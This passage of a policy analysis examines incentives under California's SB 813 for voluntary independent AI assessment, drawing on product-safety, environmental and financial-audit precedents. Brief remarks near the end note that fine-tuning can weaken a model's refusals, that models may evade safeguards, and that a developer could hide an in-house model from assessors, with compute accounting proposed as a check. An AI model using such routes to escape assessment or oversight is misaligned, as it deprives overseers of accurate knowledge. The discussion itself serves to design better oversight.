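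Amendments made in July 2026, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), added the sentence that became law. That sentence makes the fact that someone performed an audit relevant to a lawsuit over harm. Courts could probably have considered such an audit anyway. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that judges already weigh whether a defendant followed industry standards, so a good certificate would help a careful developer without any special defence.

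An audit can also hurt the developer that commissioned it. The clause does not require a favourable result, and an injured person's lawyer could use a critical report to show that the developer knew about a danger and released the model anyway. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer not to commission an audit.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, warned of the opposite effect, that companies might buy audits defensively in case a court held the absence of one against them. It asked the Legislature to prevent courts from doing so. The enacted law provides only that failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability, so a lawyer could still ask a jury why a developer skipped an audit that its rivals had bought. This may be the law's strongest legal incentive, but it will stay weak until the state identifies some standards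 and a few rivals volunteer.

A stronger liability shield could return in Congress. The California State Senate's *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California’s AI rules* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped devise Fathom's model, thinks a federal shield would be the easiest proposal for AI companies to unite behind.

### What a shield is worth

An illustrative calculation shows why the form of the protection matters so much. Suppose a developer faces a 5% chance each year of a lawsuit with $200 million at stake, and a yearly assessment costs $2 million. The legal value of certification is the chance of a suit multiplied by the sum at stake and by the reduction in the chance of losing.

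If certification cuts the chance of losing by 10 percentage points, it is worth 0.05 × $200 million × 0.10, or $1 million a year, and the developer refuses. If it cuts the chance by 50 points, it is worth $5 million a year, and the developer accepts. The developer breaks even at 20 points, where certification is worth the $2 million a year it costs. The 2025 defence was plainly above 20 points, and the enacted clause is probably well below.

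A small firm gains less from the same shield because it has less to lose. If its assets total $10 million, a larger judgment would bankrupt it but could not take more than that. A 50-point reduction is worth $250,000 a year to such a firm, so it would refuse an assessment that costs $2 million even under a generous law.

The $5 million is a private gain. If the certificate changes what happens in court but not how often the model hurts people, the developer saves that money because injured people don't recover it. The public benefits overall only if assessment prevents enough harm to outweigh their loss.

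Legal protection and extra sales can together justify the cost of an assessment. A developer that gains $1 million in court and $1.5 million in extra profit from sales has reason to buy a $2 million assessment. The Judiciary Committee similarly suggested that the trust of businesses, consumers and government buyers might be enough of a reward without any immunity.

### Customers

Small firms usually seek a certificate because a large customer asks for one. A start-up that sells triage software may have to answer a separate questionnaire for each hospital, and one accepted certificate could replace many of them. But this benefit disappears if each state or customer wants a different certificate. The California Chamber of Commerce made this argument against SB 813, saying that small and medium-sized businesses may lack the resources for several overlapping audit regimes.

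A frontier developer has more bargaining power, because a bank that wants the most capable model has only a few suppliers to choose from and may accept whatever evidence they offer. Governments have more leverage than banks. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If the department had required an independent assessment, a $2 million fee would hardly have deterred them.

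Britain has used purchasing in this way for computer security. Since 2014 the government has awarded certain contracts only to suppliers that hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers basic protections such as software updates and access controls. Firms can still choose not to hold one if they are willing to forgo those contracts.

California has passed up similar chances. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 892, which would have created a purchasing standard for automated decision systems, partly because he expected delays and higher costs. The January 2026 version of SB 813, as CalMatters reproduces it, would have had a state commission recommend purchasing requirements for AI. The enacted law includes neither the commission nor any preference for assessed products. The executive branch could still add that preference without reviving the liability shield, which looks like its best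 available incentive for developers to volunteer.

### Insurers

Insurers could give developers a reason to be assessed, as the 2025 bill tried to do by law. An insurer that pays for the harm an AI system causes has a reason to demand a good assessment and to charge the developer less after one. Unlike a liability shield, insurance leaves money to compensate the victim.

Interest in specialist AI insurance has grown as ordinary policies have become less dependable. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies excluding AI-related claims. A start-up whose customers require it to have cover may then need a specialist insurer, which may require an assessment.

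Insurance gives a frontier developer much less reason to be assessed, because the possible losses are too large and too unfamiliar. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure lower. The month before, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case brought by authors. A catastrophe could cost far more. A developer that must bear most of such a loss gains little from a discount on insurance for the small part that is covered.

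### Reputation and the threat of regulation

Supporters of SB 813 expected assessment to become a selling point. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes companies opting in to earn "a trusted signal" and legal clarity. The June 2026 version might have provided that signal, because it included an advanced safety standard for systems that went well beyond the legal minimum. The Legislature removed that standard in August. A developer can still advertise a report from a state-designated assessor, but it can't claim the state's endorsement, and few consumers will know what an IVO is.

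A developer may attract more attention by staying out of a scheme than by joining it. If four of five frontier developers publish independent assessments, journalists and investors will ask about the fifth. They are unlikely to notice one missing certificate among thousands of small software firms. Reputational pressure is therefore strongest where there are few developers and most of them join.

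Developers may also volunteer to try to avoid compulsory rules. The voluntary approach has political appeal. Politico's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported that McNerney's voluntary bill had drawn support from people who had opposed a broader AI bill the year before. But all developers benefit if a new law is averted, so each would prefer that its rivals volunteer. A small firm has almost no influence on the outcome, so this motive gives it no reason to pay for an assessment.

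For years, the threat of compulsory audits in California was not very credible. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists four bills, on frontier models, health care and chatbots, that required independent audits in earlier versions but not in their final form. No such requirement had become law in the state by July 2026. Illinois then made audits compulsory for large frontier developers, and the White House set its December deadline, so the largest companies can no longer avoid compulsory assessment by volunteering, though they may still hope to influence the details.

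Some developers say they want outside testing to be mandatory. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for models above a threshold of computing power to undergo mandatory testing by qualified third parties. Anthropic also supported SB 813, describing independent evaluation as a way to "check the homework" of developers. This support may well be sincere, but it is also in Anthropic's interest, because a company that already pays for outside tests is at a disadvantage against rivals that don't, and a legal duty to test would remove that disadvantage.

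The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* favored the voluntary approach but warned lawmakers against creating expectations too early about what rules should exist. Developers who share this worry have a reason not to volunteer, since each one that does makes assessment look more normal and a later mandate easier to pass.

### The wrong volunteers

A voluntary scheme isn't useful just because companies join it, since those that join may be the ones the public should worry about. Economists call this adverse selection. The standard example is health insurance, which appeals most to people who expect to fall ill.

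The same thing can happen with a liability shield. With the same illustrative 50-point shield and $2 million assessment, a careful developer with a 1% yearly chance of facing the $200 million suit would decline, because the shield is worth only $1 million to it. A riskier developer with a 10% chance would sign up, because the shield is worth $10 million to it. If the assessor passes both kinds of developer, a certificate indicates that its holder is riskier.

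A stricter test helps, but it isn't enough by itself. Suppose the riskier developer would have to spend $12 million on repairs to pass. It now stays out, but so does the careful one, because its $1 million gain still doesn't cover the $2 million fee. If a certificate also opens the way to contracts worth $3 million in profit to either company, the careful developer joins because it gains $4 million for the same fee. The riskier one stays out because it would gain $13 million but pay $14 million in repairs and fees. Careful developers volunteer when the test is hard for riskier ones to pass and the reward doesn't grow with a company's own riskiness.

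### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later launched Responsible Care, a large voluntary scheme. All the association's members had to adopt its code of safety and environmental practice. In the scheme's early years, no outside assessor checked whether they had done so, and the association was reluctant to punish those that hadn't.

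King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. Companies that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members.

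The first finding is only partly evidence of adverse selection, because companies had to join the programme to join the trade association, and they may have wanted the association's other services. The second is more damaging. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) later compared members' plants with statistically similar plants of non-members and found that the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. Members may have relied on the programme's good name instead of spending money on cleaner plants.

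An AI industry code without outside checks would invite the same behaviour. Researchers could discover the problem because toxic emissions were reported to the government. No comparable public record shows how often each AI developer's models come close to causing serious harm.

### TRUSTe and Energy Star

TRUSTe, an American company, sold privacy seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, checked sites with the seal against an independent database that flagged sites for problems such as unwanted software and junk email. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

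The database measured a site's general conduct, not just the privacy promises that TRUSTe certified, so a flagged site had not necessarily broken TRUSTe's rules. But a visitor who took the seal as a sign of a safe site would have been misled, because certified sites were more likely to be flagged than uncertified ones. Edelman blamed weak checking. BBBOnLine, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, had somewhat stricter requirements, and the sites that held it were better than average, though not perfect. The two seals offered much the same reward to the same kind of business, but the one that was harder to get attracted better applicants.

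TRUSTe's checks after certification were poor as well. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, said that the company had promised to review every certified site each year but had skipped the review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. The unreviewed sites had kept their seals, so visitors could not tell which sites had been reviewed. The yearly report that SB 813 would require from each assessor would not reliably expose the same failure, because it need not list the developers that the assessor has rechecked.

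Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, had a better reputation but accepted manufacturers' own claims for many products. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, set up four fictitious companies and submitted 20 invented products. The programme certified 15 of them, including an alarm clock powered by petrol. Two of the companies then received enquiries from real businesses that wanted to buy their products.

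The test showed what a dishonest company could get past the programme. It didn't measure how many real manufacturers were cheating, but the government still changed the rules. From 2011 manufacturers had to get their products tested in a recognised laboratory and the results reviewed by a recognised certifier before they could use the label. Certifiers also had to arrange tests of a sample of certified products every year.

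Manufacturers kept using the label even after it became more expensive to obtain. They had strong reasons to, since federal agencies generally have to buy efficient products and many electricity companies give rebates on labelled ones. A government can require real evidence from volunteers when it also gives them customers. Without demand from customers, even an official scheme may struggle. For example, few medical-device makers have used the voluntary outside reviews that the US Food and Drug Administration allows.

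### A voluntary standard that worked

The best precedent for ISO/IEC 42001 is ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for how organisations manage their environmental effects. It governs a company's procedures, as the AI standard does, but sets no limit on pollution. A standard designed this way seems likely to repeat the problems of Responsible Care.

Yet Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, found that certified American facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. They studied more than 3,000 facilities and controlled for their earlier emissions and legal compliance. They also tried to correct for the possibility that the companies seeking certification were those already planning to clean up, although no statistical correction can rule that out completely.

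Outside audits are the most likely reason for the difference between ISO 14001 and Responsible Care. A company certified to ISO 14001 had to satisfy an independent auditor and could lose its certificate. Potoski and Prakash still call this a "weak sword", because companies did not have to publish their audit results. Even so, the audits apparently made managers carry out some of what they had written down.

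The result is encouraging for AI management certificates, but with a large reservation, because AI developers can't measure catastrophic risk as reliably as environmental managers could measure a factory's emissions. Those managers also usually knew how to reduce emissions, and the law already punished the worst polluters.

### Who has volunteered so far

Large technology companies have been willing to obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Besides Anthropic and IBM, Amazon's cloud business announced one in November 2024 and Microsoft obtained one for its Copilot assistant in 2025, so the standard is now familiar in sales to business customers. Certification firms have also sought UKAS accreditation, presumably because they expect clients.

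Announcements don't show what share of developers take part, because companies that never applied, or applied and failed, don't issue press releases. They also don't show whether certified companies are safer than others. Nobody has compared the two groups for ISO/IEC 42001, as Edelman did for TRUSTe, so adverse selection remains possible. It seems less likely among the largest companies, which already face close public attention, than among small vendors that need a quick way to reassure buyers.

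Certification linked to insurance is newer and smaller. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that became publicly known in 2025, created a standard called AIUC-1 for AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Assessors audit a company's controls and try to make its agent misbehave. A company that passes can get insurance against some of the agent's failures. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes voice software, announced insurance for its agents on this basis.

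The early customers mostly sell agents to other businesses, which may ask who pays if an agent wrongly issues a refund or leaks a customer's data. Unlike catastrophes, these failures happen often enough for an insurer to learn from its claims which assessors' certificates are worthless, and to drop those assessors.

Frontier developers have so far volunteered most readily for certification of their management, which customers recognise and which puts no release at risk. Some also let outsiders test their models, but on terms the developers negotiate. The incentives in California's law give them little reason to accept an assessor they can't dismiss, which is the kind the Gujarat experiment supports.

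## What is the record of accredited assessors in product safety?

Governments have relied for decades on approved assessors to check electrical equipment, toys and medical devices, with mixed results. Approved laboratories have done fairly well when the test is a simple measurement that another laboratory can repeat. Assessors have done badly when a client set out to deceive them, and the authorities that approved them were often slow to notice bad assessors.

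| Regime | Who approves assessors | What they check | Why firms take part | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace equipment | Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Electrical and fire safety | Employers may use only approved equipment | Two laboratories dominated for years |
| US children's products | Private accreditors, then the Consumer Product Safety Commission | Lead, other toxic substances, physical hazards | Legal duty | False reports, found late |
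| EU medical devices | National authorities, with joint inspections since 2013 | Quality systems and design files | Legal duty for all but the simplest devices | A long fraud, then a shortage of assessors |
| US medical devices | Food and Drug Administration | Applications to sell lower-risk devices | Optional, in the hope of a faster decision | Repeated reviews and few users |

### Underwriters Laboratories and the closed list

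In 1893 William Merrill, an electrical engineer working for fire insurers, went to Chicago to inspect the wiring at the World's Fair. The next year he opened a laboratory there with insurers' money, and it became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Electric light was new, and insurers were paying for the fires it caused. The insurers who funded UL therefore lost money whenever a bad product passed, and they could see from their claims records when a test had missed something. Manufacturers later paid for the tests, and UL inspected their factories to check that goods still matched the approved sample.

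UL, which Fathom cites as a precedent for IVOs, got part of its business from government rules that named it, so it did not develop in the competitive market that Fathom wants. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, had 23 provisions that required or implied testing by either UL or Factory Mutual, another laboratory with origins in fire insurance. In 1973 OSHA wrote a procedure for accrediting other laboratories but never used it.

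A Baltimore laboratory called MET sued OSHA, and the agency settled. *Lenny and Goliath*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine*, recounts how OSHA then admitted in 1984 that it had created a "testing duopoly" and had left the 1973 procedure unused partly because of the cost. OSHA still did not finish the new rules, so MET went back to court, and in December 1987 a judge gave the agency 120 days to finish them.

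OSHA's rule in the Federal Register (1988) removed the names of UL and Factory Mutual and let any competent laboratory apply to become a "nationally recognized testing laboratory". An applicant must be able to test the specific equipment, control the use of its approval, produce credible reports and handle complaints. It must also be independent of the products' manufacturers, suppliers and vendors, and of the employers who use the products. The public can comment on each application. UL and Factory Mutual stayed recognized only temporarily, and UL had five years before it had to apply for renewal (OSHA, 1995). About twenty laboratories are now recognized.

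One contractors' association objected that the old arrangement worked and that the public trusted the familiar labels. OSHA answered that nobody had shown any loss of safety from opening the list. It is hard to tell how much approved laboratories have contributed to the safety of modern electrical equipment, because building codes and product design improved over the same century. But the episode does show how long an early advantage can last, since OSHA took fifteen years to get from its first procedure to a working one. The first firms that AI developers hire under the White House's December deadline could be just as hard to displace.

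UL has also had to assess products for which no test existed. In late 2015 hoverboards, the self-balancing electric scooters, began catching fire. UL wrote a standard for their electrical systems within months, and in February 2016 federal officials told sellers to meet it. A recall of about 500,000 boards followed in July. Engineers could write the standard that fast because they already understood how lithium batteries overheat, whereas nobody has a comparable account of how an AI model comes to evade its safeguards.

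### Children's products after 2008

In 2007 American companies recalled many toys, often for lead paint. The NBER paper *The Consumer Response to the 2007 Toy Recalls* reports that toy companies with no recalls still sold about 25% less that Christmas than in 2005. Careful toy makers therefore had a commercial reason to want credible outside tests of their rivals.

In 2008 Congress made testing compulsory for children's products. A manufacturer or importer must certify that a product meets the safety rules, based on tests by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has accepted. Most of the limits are numerical. The parts a child can reach may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead, and paint no more than 90. Certain phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, are limited to 1,000 parts per million.

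Private accreditors judge the laboratories' competence. CPSC checks the accreditation certificates and accepts each laboratory for named tests only. CPSC officials told the Government Accountability Office that running their own accreditation would have taken too much money and staff (*Consumer Product Safety Commission*, 2026). CPSC had recognised nearly 250 laboratories by the time it accepted its first "firewalled" ones, which belong to manufacturers and must show that their owners cannot influence results. By September 2025 it had accepted 702 laboratories, including 37 firewalled and 59 government ones.

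Children's products seem to have become safer. The Consumer Federation of America (2018) counted 107 toy recalls in 2007 and 15 in 2017, and gave much of the credit to the law's toy standard and testing requirement. But 2007 was an exceptionally bad year, and the same law also tightened the limits on lead and raised penalties. GAO found that violations of the rules on toxic substances fell overall between 2014 and 2024, but CPSC officials could not say why. They mentioned better compliance, but also changes in their own staffing and smaller shipments that are harder to sample, both of which may have led the agency to find fewer violations.

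A 2018 CPSC study gives better evidence about the certificates themselves. It found that shipments without one were five times as likely to break a safety rule as shipments with one. Some of that gap surely arises because importers that keep their paperwork in order are also more likely to follow safety rules, but a buyer would still learn something from the certificate. The study also found that products tested by certain laboratories broke the rules more often than other products.

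CPSC made little use of that last finding. Between 2014 and August 2025 it opened 21 investigations of laboratories, 19 of which began with information from outsiders. It analysed past violations when firewalled laboratories applied, but not for the 606 independent ones. Officials attributed this to limited resources. Yet both laboratories it expelled after those investigations were independent. According to CPSC's list of removed laboratories, one had used another laboratory's address and emblem on about 690 test reports over roughly ten years. Chinese authorities had penalised the other in June 2021 for offences that included false reports, and CPSC first withdrew its acceptance in December 2023.

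Some of the failures were clerical. One laboratory closed in spring 2024 but stayed on the public list for about 18 months. Another had lost its accreditation, and CPSC asked China's national accreditor about it in February 2025 after an email from Amazon suggested the loss. In January 2026 CPSC removed four more Chinese laboratories, two of which had concealed from it that their accreditation had been lost or suspended (CPSC, 2026). A regulator that relies on another body's accreditation needs to hear directly from the accreditor when that accreditation ends. California's agency would face the same problem if it accepted ISO accreditation as evidence of an IVO's competence.

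CPSC handled the four laboratories' old reports well by telling companies that had relied on them to get new tests from an accredited laboratory before importing or selling regulated products. SB 813 has no such requirement.

The agency had also planned to make importers file certificate data electronically from July 2026, including where each product was tested. GAO recommended that CPSC use those data to identify laboratories whose tested products keep failing, and CPSC agreed. The 2008 law also requires CPSC to review the lead limits at least every five years, but by January 2026 it had not completed any review. Children's toys changed little enough in that time for the old limits to remain useful, but an AI test left unchanged for fifteen years would be worthless.

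### PIP and the certifier that gave notice

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made silicone breast implants. To sell them in the EU it needed approval from a notified body of its choice, and it picked TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier.

TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest-risk class, TÜV also had to examine the design of PIP's main silicone implant. PIP submitted the design file on 25 February 2004, and TÜV issued a certificate 19 days later. The file named an approved gel from the supplier Nusil, but PIP had already been filling implants with its own unapproved gel for over a year.

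TÜV made 13 checks at the premises of the French breast implant maker PIP between October 1997 and January 2010 and found no breach, according to *Prothèses PIP* in the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. In March 2010, inspectors from the French health products agency found the unapproved silicone gel during a two-day visit to the factory. PIP went into liquidation later that month. About 30,000 women in France had PIP implants, and more than 18,000 of them had them removed. Tens of thousands of women in other countries were also affected. French courts later convicted PIP's managers of fraud.

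The certifier TÜV did not discover that the implant maker PIP was using unapproved gel. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's staff hid the gel when they learned that an audit was coming.

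The French courts established that TÜV's auditors had in fact checked PIP's purchasing department at audits between November 2004 and February 2009. Some of the auditors told criminal investigators that the supply of raw materials was among the first things an audit covered. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from the database, but it had not added false purchases of the approved gel, Nusil. According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, the records therefore showed that PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it.

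The auditors could have found the fraud by comparing two numbers. Calling Nusil to ask how much it had delivered would have confirmed it.

Many competent certifiers would have defended themselves as TÜV did. TÜV argued that professional standards, including the ISO standard for certifiers of management systems, called for periodic audits by sampling. In such an audit, the auditor reads some documents, questions some staff, follows a few batches and checks that the company orders and stores materials as its procedures say. TÜV said that comparing total purchases with total production was complicated and made sense only if something had aroused suspicion. It added that PIP's implants had ruptured at about the same rate as other makers' until the end of 2009.

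If that account of the standards is right, an accreditor checking TÜV against them might have found little to criticise. In its quality-system audit, TÜV checked whether PIP had a procedure for buying gel, and PIP had one. The rupture figures are also a warning, because they showed no cause for alarm for seven years, even with thousands of implants in use and doctors reporting failures.

### Ten years in court

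| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV is liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV is not liable |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court, in new cases | TÜV is liable |
| February 2017 | EU Court of Justice | Certifiers must act on warning signs; national law decides whether they pay |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Quashes the 2015 ruling and sends the case to Paris |
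| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV is liable in the cases begun later |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV is liable for part of the period |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | TÜV's fault stands; a new court must settle the dates and damages |

The EU ruling came from the case of Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV. The EU Court of Justice held that the law in force did not generally oblige a notified body to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But a notified body that had evidence of a possible breach had to take every step needed to meet its duties. The Court also held that notified bodies act to protect patients, not just to serve the manufacturer. It left to national law whether patients could claim compensation from a careless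 notified body.

As a result, the outcome depended on where a woman sued. Germany's federal court rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In France, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence announced in *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) that 13,456 women could claim against TÜV, and confirmed a provisional €3,000 for each, about €40 million in all. It turned away another 6,205 because their documents did not show that they had the certified model. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) awarded some women provisional sums of up to €6,000. It found TÜV at fault, along with its French subsidiary, which had done audits as a subcontractor.

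TÜV's lawyer said the Paris ruling contradicted both the EU judgment and a January 2021 decision by the appeal court in Versailles, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*. The Cour de cassation settled the main point in May 2023, ruling that a year without any purchase of the approved gel was an obvious anomaly that should have led TÜV to visit unannounced. But the judges in Aix had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001, before the fraud began and well before the November 2004 audit that should have exposed it. The case went to Lyon to resolve this.

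The French courts required proof only that TÜV had been careless, not that it had known about the gel. Under the immunity in the July 2026 FRONTIER Act, where it applied, claimants would have had to prove wilful misconduct. But the first women to win in France waited ten years for a final answer on fault, and some technically owed back their first payments after the 2015 ruling. Lawsuits this slow are a poor way to correct an assessor's methods, and most of the correction came from regulators.

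### Stricter supervision, then a queue

The problems with notified bodies went beyond PIP. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the same faults as one its maker had already withdrawn, and found a notified body willing to approve it. Each member state supervised its own notified bodies, but a certificate from any of them allowed a manufacturer to sell throughout the EU. Manufacturers could therefore look for the most lenient body in Europe, and the country that supervised it would bear only a small part of the resulting harm.

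From 2013, experts from the European Commission and other member states joined national authorities in inspecting notified bodies, so a country could no longer vouch for its own assessors alone. Some notified bodies lost their designation, some withdrew and others had to narrow their scope. The number designated for medical devices fell from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 in 2017. The Commission also recommended regular unannounced audits, which were hardly an established practice until then.

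A regulation adopted in 2017 made unannounced audits compulsory. For the highest-risk devices, it also requires notified bodies to check, where appropriate, that the quantities of material a manufacturer buys match the number of devices it makes, which TÜV did not do.

But every notified body had to apply again under the new regulation, and the joint assessments were slow. Only about twenty had completed the process when the regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. More than 20,000 certificates issued under the old law were due to expire by 2024. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted about 8,000 applications under the new regulation, and notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates. Hospitals worried that useful devices would disappear from the market.

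In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for most of the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others. About fifty notified bodies held the new designation by 2025, so the shortage has eased. Even so, in December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, partly to reduce delay and cost.

The EU was right to tighten supervision but unwise to begin when so few assessors were ready. As a result, devices stayed on sale for years under certificates from the system that had failed. The July FRONTIER Act would have avoided a similar queue, because no developer would have had to hire an IVO until a licensed one had room for a client.

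### The FDA's accredited reviewers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried a voluntary scheme for outside assessment of medical devices. Before selling most moderate-risk devices, a company must show the FDA that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Since a 1997 law was passed, companies have been able to submit eligible applications to an accredited reviewer instead. The reviewer assesses the application and makes a recommendation to the FDA, which then has 30 days to decide. The company pays the reviewer a negotiated price instead of paying the FDA's fee.

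Manufacturers have never used this route for more than a small minority of applications. The law originally excluded permanent implants, life-supporting devices and anything that needed clinical data, which left out many of the products whose makers would pay most for a quick decision. Small companies get a discount on the FDA's fee, so they save less by going elsewhere. Decisions were also often slower than promised, because FDA staff found gaps in the outside reviews and went through the applications again.

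When the FDA repeats a third-party review, the manufacturer pays for one review and then waits for another. In an agreement with industry that took effect in late 2017, the FDA committed to training and auditing the reviewers and publishing their performance so that it could stop routinely repeating their work. The repetition was understandable, because the FDA remained responsible for the decision and applicants chose and paid the reviewers, who therefore had a reason to please them.

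A parallel scheme for factory inspections attracted even less interest. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office reported that accredited organisations had carried out two inspections in more than two and a half years. A manufacturer that hired one had to pay for the inspection and risked an unfavourable finding, while the FDA might not have inspected the factory for years. AI developers considering an IVO in California are in much the same position.

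The FDA later had more success with similar assessors. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit by an approved organisation can serve regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Japan. Canada made the program the only accepted route for many devices from 2019, and manufacturers joined in large numbers. Joining gave them access to the Canadian market, which they could not otherwise enter, and fewer inspections in the other countries. SB 813's provision for accepting audit reports from elsewhere could have a little of the same effect if Illinois or the federal government makes audits compulsory.

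### What carries over to AI

Tests are the part of product safety accreditation that carries over least to AI. If two competent laboratories measure the lead in a toy, they should get nearly the same number, and the law sets the limit. The twenty-person testing firm from earlier sections has neither advantage. It may report that a model gave novices no meaningful help with a pathogen, and a week later another team with better prompts may get that help from the same model. PUBLIC found that mature accreditation schemes do not always suit new technologies, even within the same industry, and that schemes built on outside assessors and fixed rules adapt least easily. It also noted that long reviews delayed some AI schemes, which soon went back under review because the market had changed.

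Physical products also stay the same for longer than AI models. A cot that passes in March is the same cot in June unless the manufacturer changes a part, and American rules on children's products require a new test after a material change. That rule would be worth copying, but someone would have to define a material change to a model. Additional training on a small set of examples can weaken a model's refusals without most users noticing a difference. A new tool or a looser filter can do the same without altering the model itself. Assessors could never keep up if every adjustment triggered a full assessment, but if no adjustment did, the certificate would soon be out of date.

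In product safety, records of failures let an authority eventually discover that an assessor had been passing bad products. UL's insurers had fire claims, and doctors reported ruptured implants. AI catastrophes are too rare to provide such a record, so authorities will have to rely on planting faults to see whether assessors find them, and on rechecking assessors' work.

AI models should be easier to check than implants in one respect. TÜV certified a design, but PIP filled thousands of implants with something else. Copies of a model are identical, and an assessor can record a digital fingerprint of the file it tested. An altered file would have a different fingerprint. But most people use a frontier model through its developer's servers and never see the file, so a fingerprint protects the public only if an assessor can arrive without notice and compare it with what the servers are running.

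The comparison of gel with implants has an AI counterpart. A developer could show an assessor what looks like a complete set of models while training or using another one in-house. Training takes a lot of computing power, so an assessor could add up what the declared models and experiments needed and compare the total with the company's computing bills. A large unexplained difference would justify further questions, as the lack of gel orders should have done, but it would not prove deception, since researchers waste a lot of computing power on runs that fail. None of the American laws and bills requires this check, but California's agency could ask applicants whether they know how to do it.

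*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity and medical software. Governments did more of the auditing themselves where the risks to outsiders were large and uncertain, where the information was sensitive and where checking was expensive. All three conditions apply to dangerous-capability tests, so Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in the most safety-critical model tests. They would leave more of the work on governance and security to private firms under public supervision.

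Their study describes who does the auditing but does not measure which arrangement works best. The PIP case gives the proposal some support, since government inspectors found in two days what a private certifier had missed for years, although the inspectors had the benefit of a rising number of rupture reports. Cost is the harder objection. OSHA left its first accreditation procedure unused partly because of the cost, and CPSC relies on others to judge laboratories for the same reason. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. A government that won't pay for them will depend on private assessors even for the most dangerous tests, and should at least keep enough experts to repeat some of those tests itself.

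## What is the record of oversight in financial audit?

Private firms have audited the accounts of American listed companies since the 1930s, and since 2002 a public board has used its own staff to inspect a sample of those audits. Few other assessors are inspected so closely, and researchers have studied the results for two decades. This research should show whether inspection can keep assessors careful when their clients pay them.

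### What a financial auditor certifies

Managers write a company's accounts. The auditor, an outside accounting firm, then gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly, in all material respects, under published accounting rules. Its staff trace a sample of sales back to orders and payments, ask banks to confirm balances, watch employees count stock, and question managers' estimates, such as how many customers will never pay. At larger listed companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on internal controls, the checks meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts.

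A clean opinion gives reasonable assurance about a company's accounts, but it is not a judgment of the business. KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank a clean opinion in February 2023, two weeks before the bank failed. The bank had disclosed the fall in value of its bonds, so the accounts may well have been accurate. An auditor who has substantial doubt that a company will survive another year must say so in a going-concern opinion, and KPMG's report contained no such warning.

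Congress required audited accounts in the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, a few years after the stock market crash. A listed company that stops filing them can lose its listing. Unlike a risky AI developer under SB 813, a listed company with something to hide therefore can't simply opt out. An honest company also knows that its listed rivals are paying for the same check. But companies still choose and pay their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did.

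### Peer review and Arthur Andersen

Before 2002, American accounting firms oversaw one another. From the late 1970s, their professional institute ran a programme in which each firm with listed clients had another firm review its work every three years. The reviewers read files from a sample of audits and gave an opinion on the firm's system of quality control, which covered training, supervision and second opinions. The largest firms reviewed each other, so a firm that reviewed a rival harshly could expect a rival to review its own work before long. None of the largest firms failed a review in more than twenty years.

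The programme had some value among smaller firms. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, found that firms gained clients after clean reviews and lost them after bad ones, so clients evidently found the reports useful.

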